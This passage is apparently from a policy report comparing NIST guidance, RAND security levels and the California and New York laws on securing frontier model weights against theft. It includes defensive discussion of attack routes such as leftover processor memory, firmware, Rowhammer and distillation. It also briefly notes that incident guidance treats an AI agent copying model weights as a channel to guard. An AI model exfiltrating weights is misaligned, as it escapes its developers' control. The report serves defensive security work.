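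The NIST profile and RAND's benchmark are closer on monitoring, where both call for automated detection of unusual activity. RAND's benchmark adds human review of sensitive uses of the weights, frequent searches for intruders already inside, and comparisons of each system with a known good configuration. A company that follows the NIST profile conscientiously may already do much of this.

RAND also includes two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that a thief who defeats one layer still has to defeat the others. The tasks on protecting weights in SP 800-218A have no equivalent requirement for independent layers. A developer could encrypt its weights, restrict access to them and monitor their use, but run all three protections through the same administrator account. An attacker who took over that account would defeat all three.

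RAND's benchmarks also cover the servers that answer customers' requests and copies that another organization runs on its own premises, while SP 800-218A leaves out deployment and operation. A rule meant to stop an attacker has to cover every copy of the weights, because the attacker will look for the easiest one to steal.

### Cost and flexibility

Scaling protection to the model's risk is usually cheaper, at least at first. A developer can begin with the measures that reduce the most risk for the money and stop when the rest seem too expensive. This approach suits small firms and any company whose model would cause little public harm if stolen.

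A company that chooses which attacker to defend against commits itself to a more complete set of measures, including some it may not need. RAND groups insiders with criminal hackers because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures against both, so a company worried mainly about hackers also pays for an insider program. That program helps somewhat against hackers too, since they often steal an employee's login and pose as that employee.

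The burden of security grows quickly with the attacker's capability. A company can get much of SL1 by using modern commercial cloud services. By SL4, security interferes with ordinary research, and at SL5 it can take priority over keeping the service running. For example, engineers may be unable to connect an outside device to diagnose a serious fault on an isolated SL5 network. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

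More recent proposals aim to make that level practical. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim for an updatable data center standard that accounts for productivity. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built facilities for running models, with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. These facilities would operate with limited connectivity and fixed software. Even if the design works, a company that changes its models every few weeks would find it hard to operate under those constraints.

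Competition makes these costs harder to accept. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that an American AI company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if other leading companies don't do the same. Some of the harm from weak security also falls on others. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a company's systems and saves it for a war, the company's profits may not suffer in peacetime. A company that considers only the risk to itself therefore has little reason to pay for a defense against this.

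Commercial pressure can weaken protection more easily when protection is scaled to risk, because the company can adjust both its estimate of the risk and its judgment of how much protection is proportionate. Pressure can also affect which attackers a company chooses to defend against. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned to raise its security to SL2 for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. DeepMind may have changed this plan since Nevo wrote, but it shows how a company can increase security in response to danger and still aim too low. Describing the plan by the attackers it would stop makes that shortfall much easier to see.

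Fixed levels have a disadvantage for security teams, however. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from a company's own weaknesses. A team might spend months completing the last item on a list while an unusual storage system that isn't on the list remains exposed. RAND presents its 2024 benchmarks as a starting point, not a complete standard, so companies can replace a measure with something that works equally well. The more they do this, the more the benchmarks resemble NIST's flexible guidance.

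### What an outsider can check

An outsider has trouble checking whether a company's security is proportionate to a model's risk. A reviewer would have to examine the company's estimates of capability, harm and theft, then decide how much security they justify. Two reviewers could inspect the same defenses and disagree because they view the model's risk differently. RAND notes that under flexible frameworks in general, organizations without shared expectations can arrive at very different ideas of what robust security requires. Such differences may be acceptable when a company is protecting only its own business, but they are a problem when the public depends on the company's security.

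The SL3 measures are more concrete. A reviewer can check whether one employee acting alone can export the weights, or whether staff can copy them through the research interface, without knowing whether the model could help someone make a toxin. A RAND study of security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care identifies clear requirements and a way to verify compliance as two of the foundations of an effective regime. Its guiding principles also include proportionality, so the approach that is easier to check need not impose the same requirements on everyone.

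Checking the controls doesn't prove that the attacker would fail. A company can test this only indirectly, for example with the kind of red team that RAND recommends at SL3, a first-rate, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code. Such a team also tests what an insider could do. If it fails, a real attacker might still succeed, and few private teams could imitate a top-priority operation by a major intelligence agency.

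### When the estimates are wrong

Both rules depend on judgments that may be wrong, but the errors have different effects. Under risk-scaled protection, a mistake in any probability or harm figure can change how much security the developer applies, and the developer might not notice because each step still looks reasonable. In the case of Model Y, underestimating the state's chance of success by a factor of ten made a serious risk look acceptable.

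A developer that bases protection on the attacker's capability doesn't need to choose between 0.03 and 0.30. It can decide that a hostile state would plausibly want Model Y and could do serious harm with it, and then defend against that state. Those defenses also protect against less capable attackers, so the developer can be quite wrong about the number of criminals without being exposed to them. This is a considerable advantage when the evidence on probabilities is so poor.

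The plan's weakness is that it depends on choosing the right attacker. If the developer of Model Y plans only for criminals, it can complete every SL3 measure, pass every test and still leave an expected harm of about 12. Preparing for a leading state when only criminals would want the model is less dangerous but can be very expensive. The company may spend years on isolated networks it doesn't need and delay useful research.

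The developer could also plan for the right attacker but choose the wrong defenses. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct the most capable states. They also disagreed about two measures that directly protect weights, which were limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them and restricting access to a few dozen people or fewer. If controls designed to stop a state only halve its chance of stealing Model Y, from 0.30 to 0.15, the expected harm is still 6.1, above the developer's limit, and someone told only that the system is SL4 would not know this.

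Attackers also improve, so a benchmark becomes less reliable with age. A company that reached SL3 under the 2024 list can't assume that its protections would still stop criminals in 2026. Risk-scaled protection can also become outdated, but the developer can update its risk estimate without waiting for a revised standard.

### Using risk to choose the attacker

A developer could use the risk estimate to decide which attackers it needs to stop, and then use RAND's levels to decide how. For each threat profile from AI 800-1, it would first consider who could cause serious harm with the weights, how those people might get them, and who might steal the weights and pass them on.

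The imaginary company worried about an extremist group should aim for SL3. The group's lack of hackers might suggest SL1 or SL2, but the group might recruit an employee, and RAND does not expect security below SL3 to hold against insiders. The company can reach this conclusion without deciding whether the chance of a successful recruitment is 1 percent or 5 percent.

The company would then have a deadline as well as a security level to meet. If SL3 takes six to 12 months and training takes four, the company should start on security well before it starts the training run. Securing a model like Y could take years, and the company might have to postpone the model or make it less capable in the areas that would attract state attackers.

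The company would still have to estimate some probabilities. Almost any model might interest a state to some degree, and defending every model against the most capable states would be impractical, so the company would have to decide when that interest is serious enough to justify SL4 or SL5. RAND suggests that companies could protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. A company could extend this to attackers by assuming that a capable state wants any model with dangerous cyber abilities, and lower its security only if it had strong evidence otherwise. Under the second draft of AI 800-1, the same uncertainty could just as easily lead it to do nothing.

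## How a developer can show that it followed the guidance

A developer that follows NIST's guidance on weights may have to prove it to a customer, a cloud company or a regulator. SP 800-218A and AI 800-1 both list records that would help. Neither offers certification or gives outsiders a right to see the records, so that right has to come from a contract, a purchasing rule or a law.

### The records each document lists

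Each practice in AI 800-1 ends with examples of documentation. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft describes these as information a developer could share with the public or with selected parties. The second draft adds internal record-keeping as a purpose, so a developer could produce all the example records on theft without sharing any of them.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
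| Evidence on theft | A summary, including results of red-team exercises and penetration tests | The same, for unauthorized access |
| Risk assessments | Those on theft, made periodically or before major decisions | One for each threat profile, none specifically on theft |
| Acceptable risk | The company's thresholds | How it chose its mitigations, and why they are adequate |
| Plans | A roadmap of feasible mitigations, with steps to take if they fall short | Much the same, plus plans for updating it |
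| Security measures | A summary | A summary, possibly with references to the standards used |

The second draft therefore drops two records, the assessments of theft risk and the thresholds. A reviewer who had both could check whether the company had compared them before it started training. The threat profiles in the second draft should also predate training, but they show only that the company had considered misuse, which could happen without theft.

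For security testing, both drafts list only the results and no details of the team. A reviewer can't conclude much from the testers' failure to get in without knowing whether they had three days or three months.

A company can replace a recommended practice with another, but it should keep similar records and explain why its alternative works at least as well. It can also withhold sensitive details or share them only with national security authorities. This is reasonable for weights, since a thief who knew how much outbound traffic triggers an alarm could avoid setting it off. But outsiders will usually learn less about a company's security than about its model.

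The second draft of AI 800-1 suggests that outside evaluators pay particular attention to the documentation for Objectives 1, 4, 5 and 6. That list leaves out Objective 3, on unauthorized access, so even auditors might pass over it.

SP 800-218A relies more on records that software creates automatically. Under task PO.3.3 (Medium priority), a developer configures its tools to generate "artifacts", or evidence that it followed its own security practices. The document's only AI example is a statement confirming the origin and integrity of training data. For weights, the obvious equivalents are access logs, records of approvals and the hash of each checkpoint. Such records are harder to invent afterwards than a manager's summary, although each tool records only the activity that passes through it.

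The file should also include the developer's security requirements and design decisions, its reasons for relaxing any requirement, and a record of the design review. The reviewer should be qualified and not have worked on the design, but can be a colleague. If several companies share the work, the file should contain the agreement that divides it between them.

### A reviewer's file

Suppose the imaginary company worried about the extremist group has trained its model and wants to sell access to a large hospital group. The hospital group hires a reviewer, and the company hands over a file containing the threat profiles, a summary of security measures, a report on a three-week penetration test, six months of approval records, and the agreement with the cloud company that runs the model. The company also lists the recommendations it did not follow and explains why.

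| Claim | Evidence | Does the file support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve every export of weights | Written policy, settings of the export tool, 14 approvals | Yes, for exports through that tool |
| The model in use is the one the company tested | Signed hash from testing, hash of the copy on the servers | Yes, if the signing key is safe |
| The company considered theft before training | Threat profile dated before the run, describing a bribed employee | Partly, since it has no estimate of the risk |
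| Nobody has stolen the weights | No alerts in six months | No, because monitoring can miss a theft |
| Organized criminals would fail | One penetration test that found no way in | Only weakly |
| A state intelligence service would fail | The same test | No |

Even a simple control, like the one in the first claim, takes a lot of work to verify. The written policy doesn't show that the developer enforced it. The settings are better evidence, and the reviewer can test them by having an employee try to export a file alone. But the settings on the day of the visit might differ from those in force in March, so the reviewer also needs a history of changes to them.

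The approval records show 14 exports, each with two names. The reviewer compares them with the network logs and finds 15 outgoing transfers large enough to be the model. The extra one is a backup that an administrator set up without using the export tool. The backup never needed approval, so it does not appear in the approval records.

The company applies the same two-person rule to the backup. The reviewer then asks who can change the rule and learns that one administrator can switch it off. Until the company fixes that too, it can accurately claim only that ordinary staff cannot export weights alone.

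Claims about attackers are harder to support. Suppose the company had hired three independent teams, each as capable as the attacker it fears, and all three had failed. If such an attacker had a 63 percent chance of success on each attempt, three failures in a row would happen about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). So by the usual 95 percent standard, three failed attacks can't rule out an attacker who succeeds more than half the time. Ruling out a success rate above 5 percent would take 59 failures in a row.

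No company will run 59 such tests, let alone with teams as capable as a state intelligence service. The reviewer can still report which of a state's possible routes to the weights the company has closed and which it hasn't examined. If the file contains nothing on tampering with equipment before delivery, for example, the company has offered no evidence that it is protected against that attack.

The reviewer also can't tell from this file whether the company stayed within its own limits. Under the first draft, the file would have included the threshold of 1 in 1,000 and the estimate of theft risk made before training. A reviewer could have disputed the estimate, or noticed that the company raised the threshold a week before the run. Under the second draft, the company has to explain why its protections are adequate, but it doesn't have to commit to any level of risk.

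### Why there is no pass mark

Neither document sets a minimum that a developer must meet, because both let developers choose which recommendations apply to them. A company could truthfully say that it follows SP 800-218A whether it adopted every recommendation or dropped the hardest ones.

The number of tasks a developer completed wouldn't show whether it had followed the guidance on protecting weights. A developer could skip PS.1.1 and PS.1.3, which cover the storage of weights, and still complete 46 of the 48 tasks in the profile, or 96 percent. Easy tasks would also count as much as hard ones.

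In a more informative statement, the company would go through the recommendations one by one and state whether it had adopted, changed or omitted each, which systems this covered, and what evidence it had. The hospital group could then decide whether the omissions mattered, perhaps using RAND's SL3 list as a benchmark.

A fixed test might lead companies to spend money on paperwork instead of security. The US government recently gave a similar reason when it stopped requiring a common form from its software suppliers.

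### Federal purchasing

Buyers can make voluntary guidance a condition of sale, and the federal government is a very large buyer. After the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used software, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for software that agencies bought. Before using certain third-party software, agencies had to obtain a common attestation form in which the producer vouched for its own development practices, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains that the form was meant to standardize how the government checked its suppliers.

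OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB director Russell Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now sets its own policy to match its risks. It must keep an inventory of its software and hardware, but it can choose whether to use the form. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the resources created under the old rules as discretionary.

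Under the memorandum, agencies still "can reference" the SSDF and its "associated appendices". "Associated appendices" may be meant to include SP 800-218A, although that profile is a separate publication. The memorandum does not mention AI or model weights.

The change will probably increase uncertainty for companies that sell to the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), because it replaces the uniform government-wide process introduced in 2024 with an ad hoc approach. One agency might accept a signed form from an AI company while another wants to inspect its logs.

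For weights, however, the loss is probably small. The old form was a self-attestation, so agencies got the company's word, not the kind of evidence in the reviewer's file. SSDF 1.1 also has no task for weights. And agencies care mainly about the security of their own networks, while a closed model's weights usually sit on machines run by the developer or its cloud provider.

Agencies may also require a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software. For cloud platforms, OMB specifies that the list should cover the environment in which the software runs. For an AI service, such a list could reveal an outdated component on the servers that hold the weights, but not who can copy the weights.

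If an agency runs a closed model on its own machines, it also holds a copy of the weights, so the developer and the agency each need assurances from the other.

### Contracts

A contract can make any recommendation binding between the companies that sign it. But if the cloud company in the example promises only to "follow SP 800-218A", it can omit items and argue that the profile allows this. A better clause would state that no single employee of the cloud company can copy the weights, that the developer may test this once a year, and that the cloud company must report any suspected break-in within a day.

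This contract would also cover the inference servers, which the profile leaves out. Both companies have reason to negotiate it carefully, because the developer could lose its most valuable asset and the host could face a large claim.

The hospital group has less reason to care about theft of the weights, because it may not affect the service or the privacy of patients' data. A customer's contract is therefore a weak way to protect the public from a stolen model. People harmed by someone using the stolen copy are usually not parties to any of these contracts.

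### California's SB 53

State law does more to protect people outside those contracts. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

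Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. One is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Another is cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

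The law does not name NIST or set a level of security. A company has to describe its approach to national standards, but it could adopt a few controls from SP 800-53 and leave out SP 800-218A. The case for including the AI 800-1 drafts in the framework is even weaker. NIST called the second draft "voluntary best practices", but a government draft is not obviously a national standard or an industry consensus.

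The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. If it describes the weights, the law covers any weights the company hasn't published, including those of a model it sells through an API. If it describes the model, the duty might end when the company starts selling access, which would leave out the inference servers, as SP 800-218A does. The first reading seems more sensible, because a closed model's weights are still secret after customers begin to use it.

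Either way, the clause is narrower than AI 800-1's definition of unauthorized access. Someone who breaks in to use a model without copying it has not transferred or modified the weights, and neither has a competitor that uses the model's answers to imitate it.

The law's strength is that it makes a company keep its own promises. A large frontier developer that breaks its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. If the framework states that two people must approve every export of weights, the backup in the reviewer's file could become a legal problem. Lawyers may therefore prefer a vaguer commitment, such as "appropriate access controls".

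The maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the threshold, so it may matter less than the publicity. A company can weaken its promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It may redact details to protect its security or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

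An outsider reading the published framework can't tell whether the company follows it, but some employees can. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report the company to the attorney general or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, which includes breaking its own framework. A security engineer who knew that an administrator could switch off the two-person rule could use this protection.

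The rules on reporting incidents are less useful. Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under this definition, a company that discovered a complete copy of its model on a criminal group's server would not have to report it until someone got hurt, when the warning would be much less valuable.

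SB 53 also has a procedure for giving federal guidance legal force. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A company that chooses to follow the designated document violates state law if it then fails to meet those standards. AI 800-1 would be a poor candidate because its practice on reporting covers only misuse and sets no deadline.

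### New York's RAISE Act

New York will apply similar rules from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will have to publish frameworks that explain, among other things, their cybersecurity practices. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that companies will have 72 hours to report incidents.

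The amendment brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum for later violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. A company can probably write one framework for both states, so it has another reason to choose its promises carefully.

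### What companies claim in public

AI companies have described their security in different ways, and some descriptions are easier to check than others. When Anthropic raised its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it gave a count of its controls and described the kind of attacker they were meant to stop. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind chose one of RAND's security levels. OpenAI has published success rates for simulated attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

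A company that cites SP 800-53 or SP 800-218A tells readers little unless it also says which items it adopted and for which systems, because two companies could both cite SP 800-53 and have quite different defenses. Readers would learn more from one precise promise, such as that no employee acting alone can copy the weights of the company's most capable model, than from a list of NIST publications.

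## Later NIST documents that bear on model weights

NIST has finished SP 800-218A but not AI 800-1. The agency has since started several other projects, which cover some of the places where companies store or use weights.

### Where SP 800-218A and AI 800-1 stand

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page last updated on October 20, 2026, lists both SP 800-218A and AI 800-1 as sources for new security guidance. The page cites SP 800-218A by number alone, as NIST does for finished publications, but labels the other "Draft NIST AI 800-1".

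Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed on March 15, 2025. In the 19 months since, NIST has neither completed nor withdrawn the document, so it is probably best described as dormant. NIST has continued the series in the meantime with AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models, and AI 800-4, which draws on workshops and a literature review.

A final version of AI 800-1 could restore the comparison between theft risk and risk tolerance before training, or drop the advice on halting. Anyone who writes AI 800-1 into a contract or a published safety framework should therefore specify the January 2025 draft. A company can also follow the stricter procedure in the July 2024 draft, but it shouldn't present that procedure as NIST's current advice.

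### The revoked order and the renamed institute

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 five days after NIST published the second draft. He then signed another order (reproduced on CustomsMobile, a legal-text website) that required three White House advisers, together with the heads of relevant agencies, to "immediately review" all actions taken under the revoked order. The review covered both NIST documents, because NIST wrote them to carry out section 4.1 of the revoked order. NIST evidently kept both, as it was still building on them in October 2026.

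The revocation removed the instruction to write the guidance, but NIST kept its authority to publish it. For a 2026 draft on data centers, for example, NIST relies on the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes it responsible for security standards for federal information systems. SP 800-218A and AI 800-1 were voluntary from the start, so the revocation did not release developers from any legal duty to follow them.

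Companies no longer had to tell the government under section 4.2 how they protected their model weights. NIST could have learned from those reports which protections companies used in practice, and that would have helped it finish AI 800-1.

The institute behind AI 800-1 has been renamed twice since. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes CAISI as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main role appeared more or less unchanged, although the new name signaled a shift away from "safety". Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security.

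The second change followed an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term also covers ordinary AI systems, so it does not indicate how capable a model is. NIST has not changed its older publications, and both drafts of AI 800-1 still carry the institute's original name.

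The center's current duties may affect which parts of AI 800-1 NIST finishes. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, those duties include developing guidelines to "measure and improve the security" of AI systems and evaluating models for demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons. Protecting weights fits the first duty well. Advice on whether to build or release a risky model fits less easily, so NIST might find it simpler to complete Objective 3 as separate security guidance than the whole document.

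Staffing changes could also affect future guidance. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, says the administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason. The move would bring the center's leaders closer to AI policy decisions but might leave them less time for voluntary guidance.

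### The revision of the SSDF

NIST is also revising the SSDF, the general framework that SP 800-218A adapts. It published the first public draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) on December 17, 2025, and took comments until January 30, 2026. Booth and Souppaya, who worked on SP 800-218A, co-wrote the draft.

The SSDF revision comes from Executive Order 14306, a different order from the one behind the AI profile. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* (2025) describes the revision as adding new and improved practices, tasks and examples for developing, delivering and improving software. It revises the general framework and does not amend the AI profile, so the profile's recommendations on weights are unchanged.

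SP 800-218A labels six of its tasks "Not part of SSDF 1.1", including PS.1.3 on model weights, and gives them the next free numbers in the framework. If a later version of the SSDF used PS.1.3 for a different task, a contract that cited only "PS.1.3" could refer to either one. Citing SP 800-218A and its date in the contract would prevent this ambiguity.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is broader than the SSDF because it helps any organization manage its cybersecurity, whether or not it develops software. It lists outcomes to achieve under six headings: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts version 2.0 of this framework to AI.

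The profile, also called IR 8596, has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI to improve an organization's defenses, and "Thwart" covers withstanding attackers who use AI. The tables give each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 for each focus area, so an outcome can matter more for protecting an AI system than for using one in defense.

Only "Secure" bears directly on weights. Megas and colleagues describe it as identifying the challenges of integrating AI into an organization's systems, which fits an organization that installs a model, such as a bank, better than the company that trained it. But the bank may hold a copy of the weights, and SP 800-218A has little advice for organizations that only run a model.

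The underlying framework already has outcomes for protecting data in storage, in transit and in use. For weights, these would cover the file on a disk, the transfer to another machine and the copy in a processor's memory. The outcome for data in use is especially relevant to the bank, whose server keeps the weights in memory while it runs the model.

The bank would still need to work out how to achieve an outcome. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the profile has no specific instructions and instead points to other documents, including the SSDF. SSDF 1.1 has no task for weights, so a reader who follows that reference could miss the relevant guidance unless they already know about SP 800-218A.

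The profile's priorities, like those in SP 800-218A, rank outcomes against each other without setting a level of protection. Megas and colleagues describe the Cybersecurity Framework as a "risk-based approach", so the profile favors protection scaled to risk, and each organization judges that risk for itself.

The profile is a preliminary draft, the stage before an initial public draft. NIST (2025) released it on December 16 and held a workshop on it in January 2026. NIST's questions to readers included whether to show the three focus areas side by side or separately. Developers can use the profile to see where NIST is heading, but they have little reason yet to reorganize their security around it.

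### The control overlays

The controls in SP 800-53 have to suit any information system, so they leave many details unspecified. An overlay adapts them to one kind of system by selecting controls, rewording or adding to them, and specifying the missing details.

One existing control, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but leaves the organization to choose which. An overlay for AI developers could specify "exporting model weights" and explain that the rule also applies to backups. Developers could then follow a specific instruction, and reviewers could test it. NIST has not written such an overlay yet, but the example shows why overlays could be more useful for protecting weights than another set of priorities.

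NIST began the project with a concept paper on August 14, 2025. It names model weights as one of the components the overlays should address, and aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. It proposes five overlays:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent (a system that takes actions with limited supervision)
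- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The overlay for developers is the most relevant to protecting weights. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a mapping from SP 800-53 controls to the items that SP 800-218A identifies as critical for security and to the practices in the draft of AI 800-1. This would link SP 800-218A and AI 800-1 through individual controls. A company that had assessed a model's misuse risk under AI 800-1 could then look up controls for the model's weights instead of working them out itself.

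NIST describes this overlay as "resources pending" and started instead with predictive AI, which is typically used to help screen job applications or decide who gets a loan. Starting there makes sense because many organizations use such systems and the controls are probably easier to agree on. But stealing a credit-scoring model rarely endangers the public, and starting with predictive AI delays the overlay most relevant to dangerous models.

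Progress has been slow even on the first overlay. NIST had aimed to take one use case at a time and to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive overlay for discussion at a workshop. When NIST renamed the project in October 2026, that outline was still the newest overlay text on the project page.

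NIST could choose the overlays' controls to match a model's risk, or to stop a particular attacker, as RAND did for its SL3 list. So far NIST has presented the overlays as a way for organizations to manage their own risk, and it lets them use "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like. The developer overlay would therefore probably make the guidance easier to apply but not define when a company has done enough.

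### Data centers and the copies in use

SP 800-239, on the security of AI data centers, is mainly about the inference servers that SP 800-218A leaves out. NIST published the first public draft on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. One of its two authors works at NIST's Computer Security Division and the other at the center that used to be the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The draft responds to the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

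NIST compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which it already has security guidance, to look for differences that create new risks. It divides a data center into four zones. The storage zone holds files such as checkpoints, and the computing zone has the processors that train and run models. The access zone connects the data center to the outside, including through a gateway for customers' requests, and administrators run the data center from the management zone.

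Weights move between these zones constantly. A language model's processors often have to load the weights again to generate each token, so they keep a copy in very fast memory built into the same package as the processor. That copy must stay available while the service runs, so securing the file in the storage zone protects only one of the places where a thief could find the weights.

The table pairs some of the threats NIST describes with the measures that seem most relevant. NIST lists most threats and measures separately, so the pairings are approximate.

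| Route to the weights | What an attacker could do | Relevant measure |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover memory | Rent a processor after the developer and read data that nobody cleared | Confidential computing |
| A virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware) | Break out of it and reach the host or nearby memory | Zero trust, confidential computing |
| Firmware | Take control of a server from beneath its operating system | A hardware root of trust |
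| Links between data centers | Intercept traffic while several sites train one model | None specific to these links |
| Staff | Copy weights with an authorized account | Zero trust, monitoring |
| The customer gateway | Collect answers to train an imitation | Logging requests and answers, screening prompts |

Protecting weights takes more than ordinary file security because they can remain in a processor's memory after use. If a developer rents eight processors and spreads a 140-gigabyte model evenly across them, each holds 17.5 gigabytes of weights. If the cloud company then gives one processor to another customer without clearing its memory, that customer could read up to an eighth of the model. That is not enough to run the model, but an attacker who rented processors repeatedly might collect more.

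Firmware is the software built into hardware components. Most servers have a small separate processor, called a baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart and repair them remotely. An attacker who takes it over may get into the server, and malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disks. Access rules and monitoring tools that run on the operating system may not detect it. A hardware root of trust helps because it checks software before the server runs it, and an attacker can't easily change it.

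NIST also discusses Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs stored data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. Researchers have shown that it can work on graphics processors and badly reduce a model's accuracy. It threatens the integrity of weights rather than their secrecy. Checking a file's hash before loading it would not detect the damage, which happens in memory after loading.

### How far the proposed defenses go

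Zero trust means checking every user, device and program each time it requests access, even if it is already inside the network. NIST is too optimistic in claiming that this "prevents an attacker from accessing or stealing the AI model itself", even with one component compromised. If that component is the server that runs the model, it has permission to read the weights and will pass every check. Zero trust can stop the intruder from moving on to other machines, which is a valuable but more limited benefit.

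Confidential computing does more to protect weights in use. The hardware isolates data during processing so that neither the operating system nor the data center's operator can read it. A developer that uses it no longer has to trust every administrator at its cloud company, but does have to trust the company that made the processor. NIST also warns about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

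Measures that make training more reliable can also make the weights harder to keep secret. NIST notes that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failure can halt a training run lasting several weeks. Developers guard against this by saving checkpoints. A company that saved one every hour for 60 days would create 1,440 copies of the weights, though it would probably delete most of them. NIST recommends sensible checkpointing and techniques that recompute only the lost work. It presents these as ways to save time and money, but fewer checkpoints would also leave fewer copies to steal.

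Like AI 800-1, the draft mentions limits on data transfers. NIST notes that some high-security data centers can limit how fast data passes through their gateways, but it does not suggest a speed or explain how to set one.

NIST treats distillation as a threat that a data center hosting a model "must strive to detect and mitigate", and recommends logging requests and answers as a first step. SP 800-218A had narrowed its limits on requests to cover only users during development, so the later guidance again covers paying customers. But the logs contain customers' private conversations, which NIST also expects data centers to protect.

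The draft also lists insiders as a threat, and NIST counts autonomous AI agents as insiders. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary incident practices in October 2026 that include an AI agent's copying of model weights among the channels to guard.

### Who is responsible in a shared data center

Many developers rent machines, so at least three parties have an interest in a data center's security. NIST calls this a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Customers want their data and applications to stay private, model owners want to protect their weights from sabotage, and operators want to protect their machines from malicious code that customers might run.

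The developer's and operator's interests can conflict. An operator that inspects everything running on its machines can catch malicious code more easily, but the same access might let its staff read the weights. Confidential computing keeps the staff out but makes inspection harder. NIST describes what each party needs but does not assign duties, such as clearing a processor's memory or investigating a suspicious transfer. The developer and operator still have to divide these tasks in a contract.

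The draft of SP 800-239 covers only the computing environment. NIST leaves the site's perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort. The draft therefore describes the threats from dishonest employees and tampered hardware but doesn't advise on background checks or how to inspect deliveries.

This is a serious limit for protecting weights, because a thief who cannot get in through the network may bribe a technician or steal a drive. A company that has adopted every measure in the draft could still be exposed to either. NIST intends the draft as groundwork for guidelines on the computing environment, which would later form part of a framework for the whole data center.

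### Whether NIST is moving toward security levels

In the draft SP 800-239, NIST names industrial spies and state-sponsored attackers among the threats to data centers. This is more specific than the "internal and external threats" in SP 800-218A, but NIST does not say which of these attackers a given data center should be able to stop. Operators therefore cannot use the draft to claim that they are secure against organized criminals or states.

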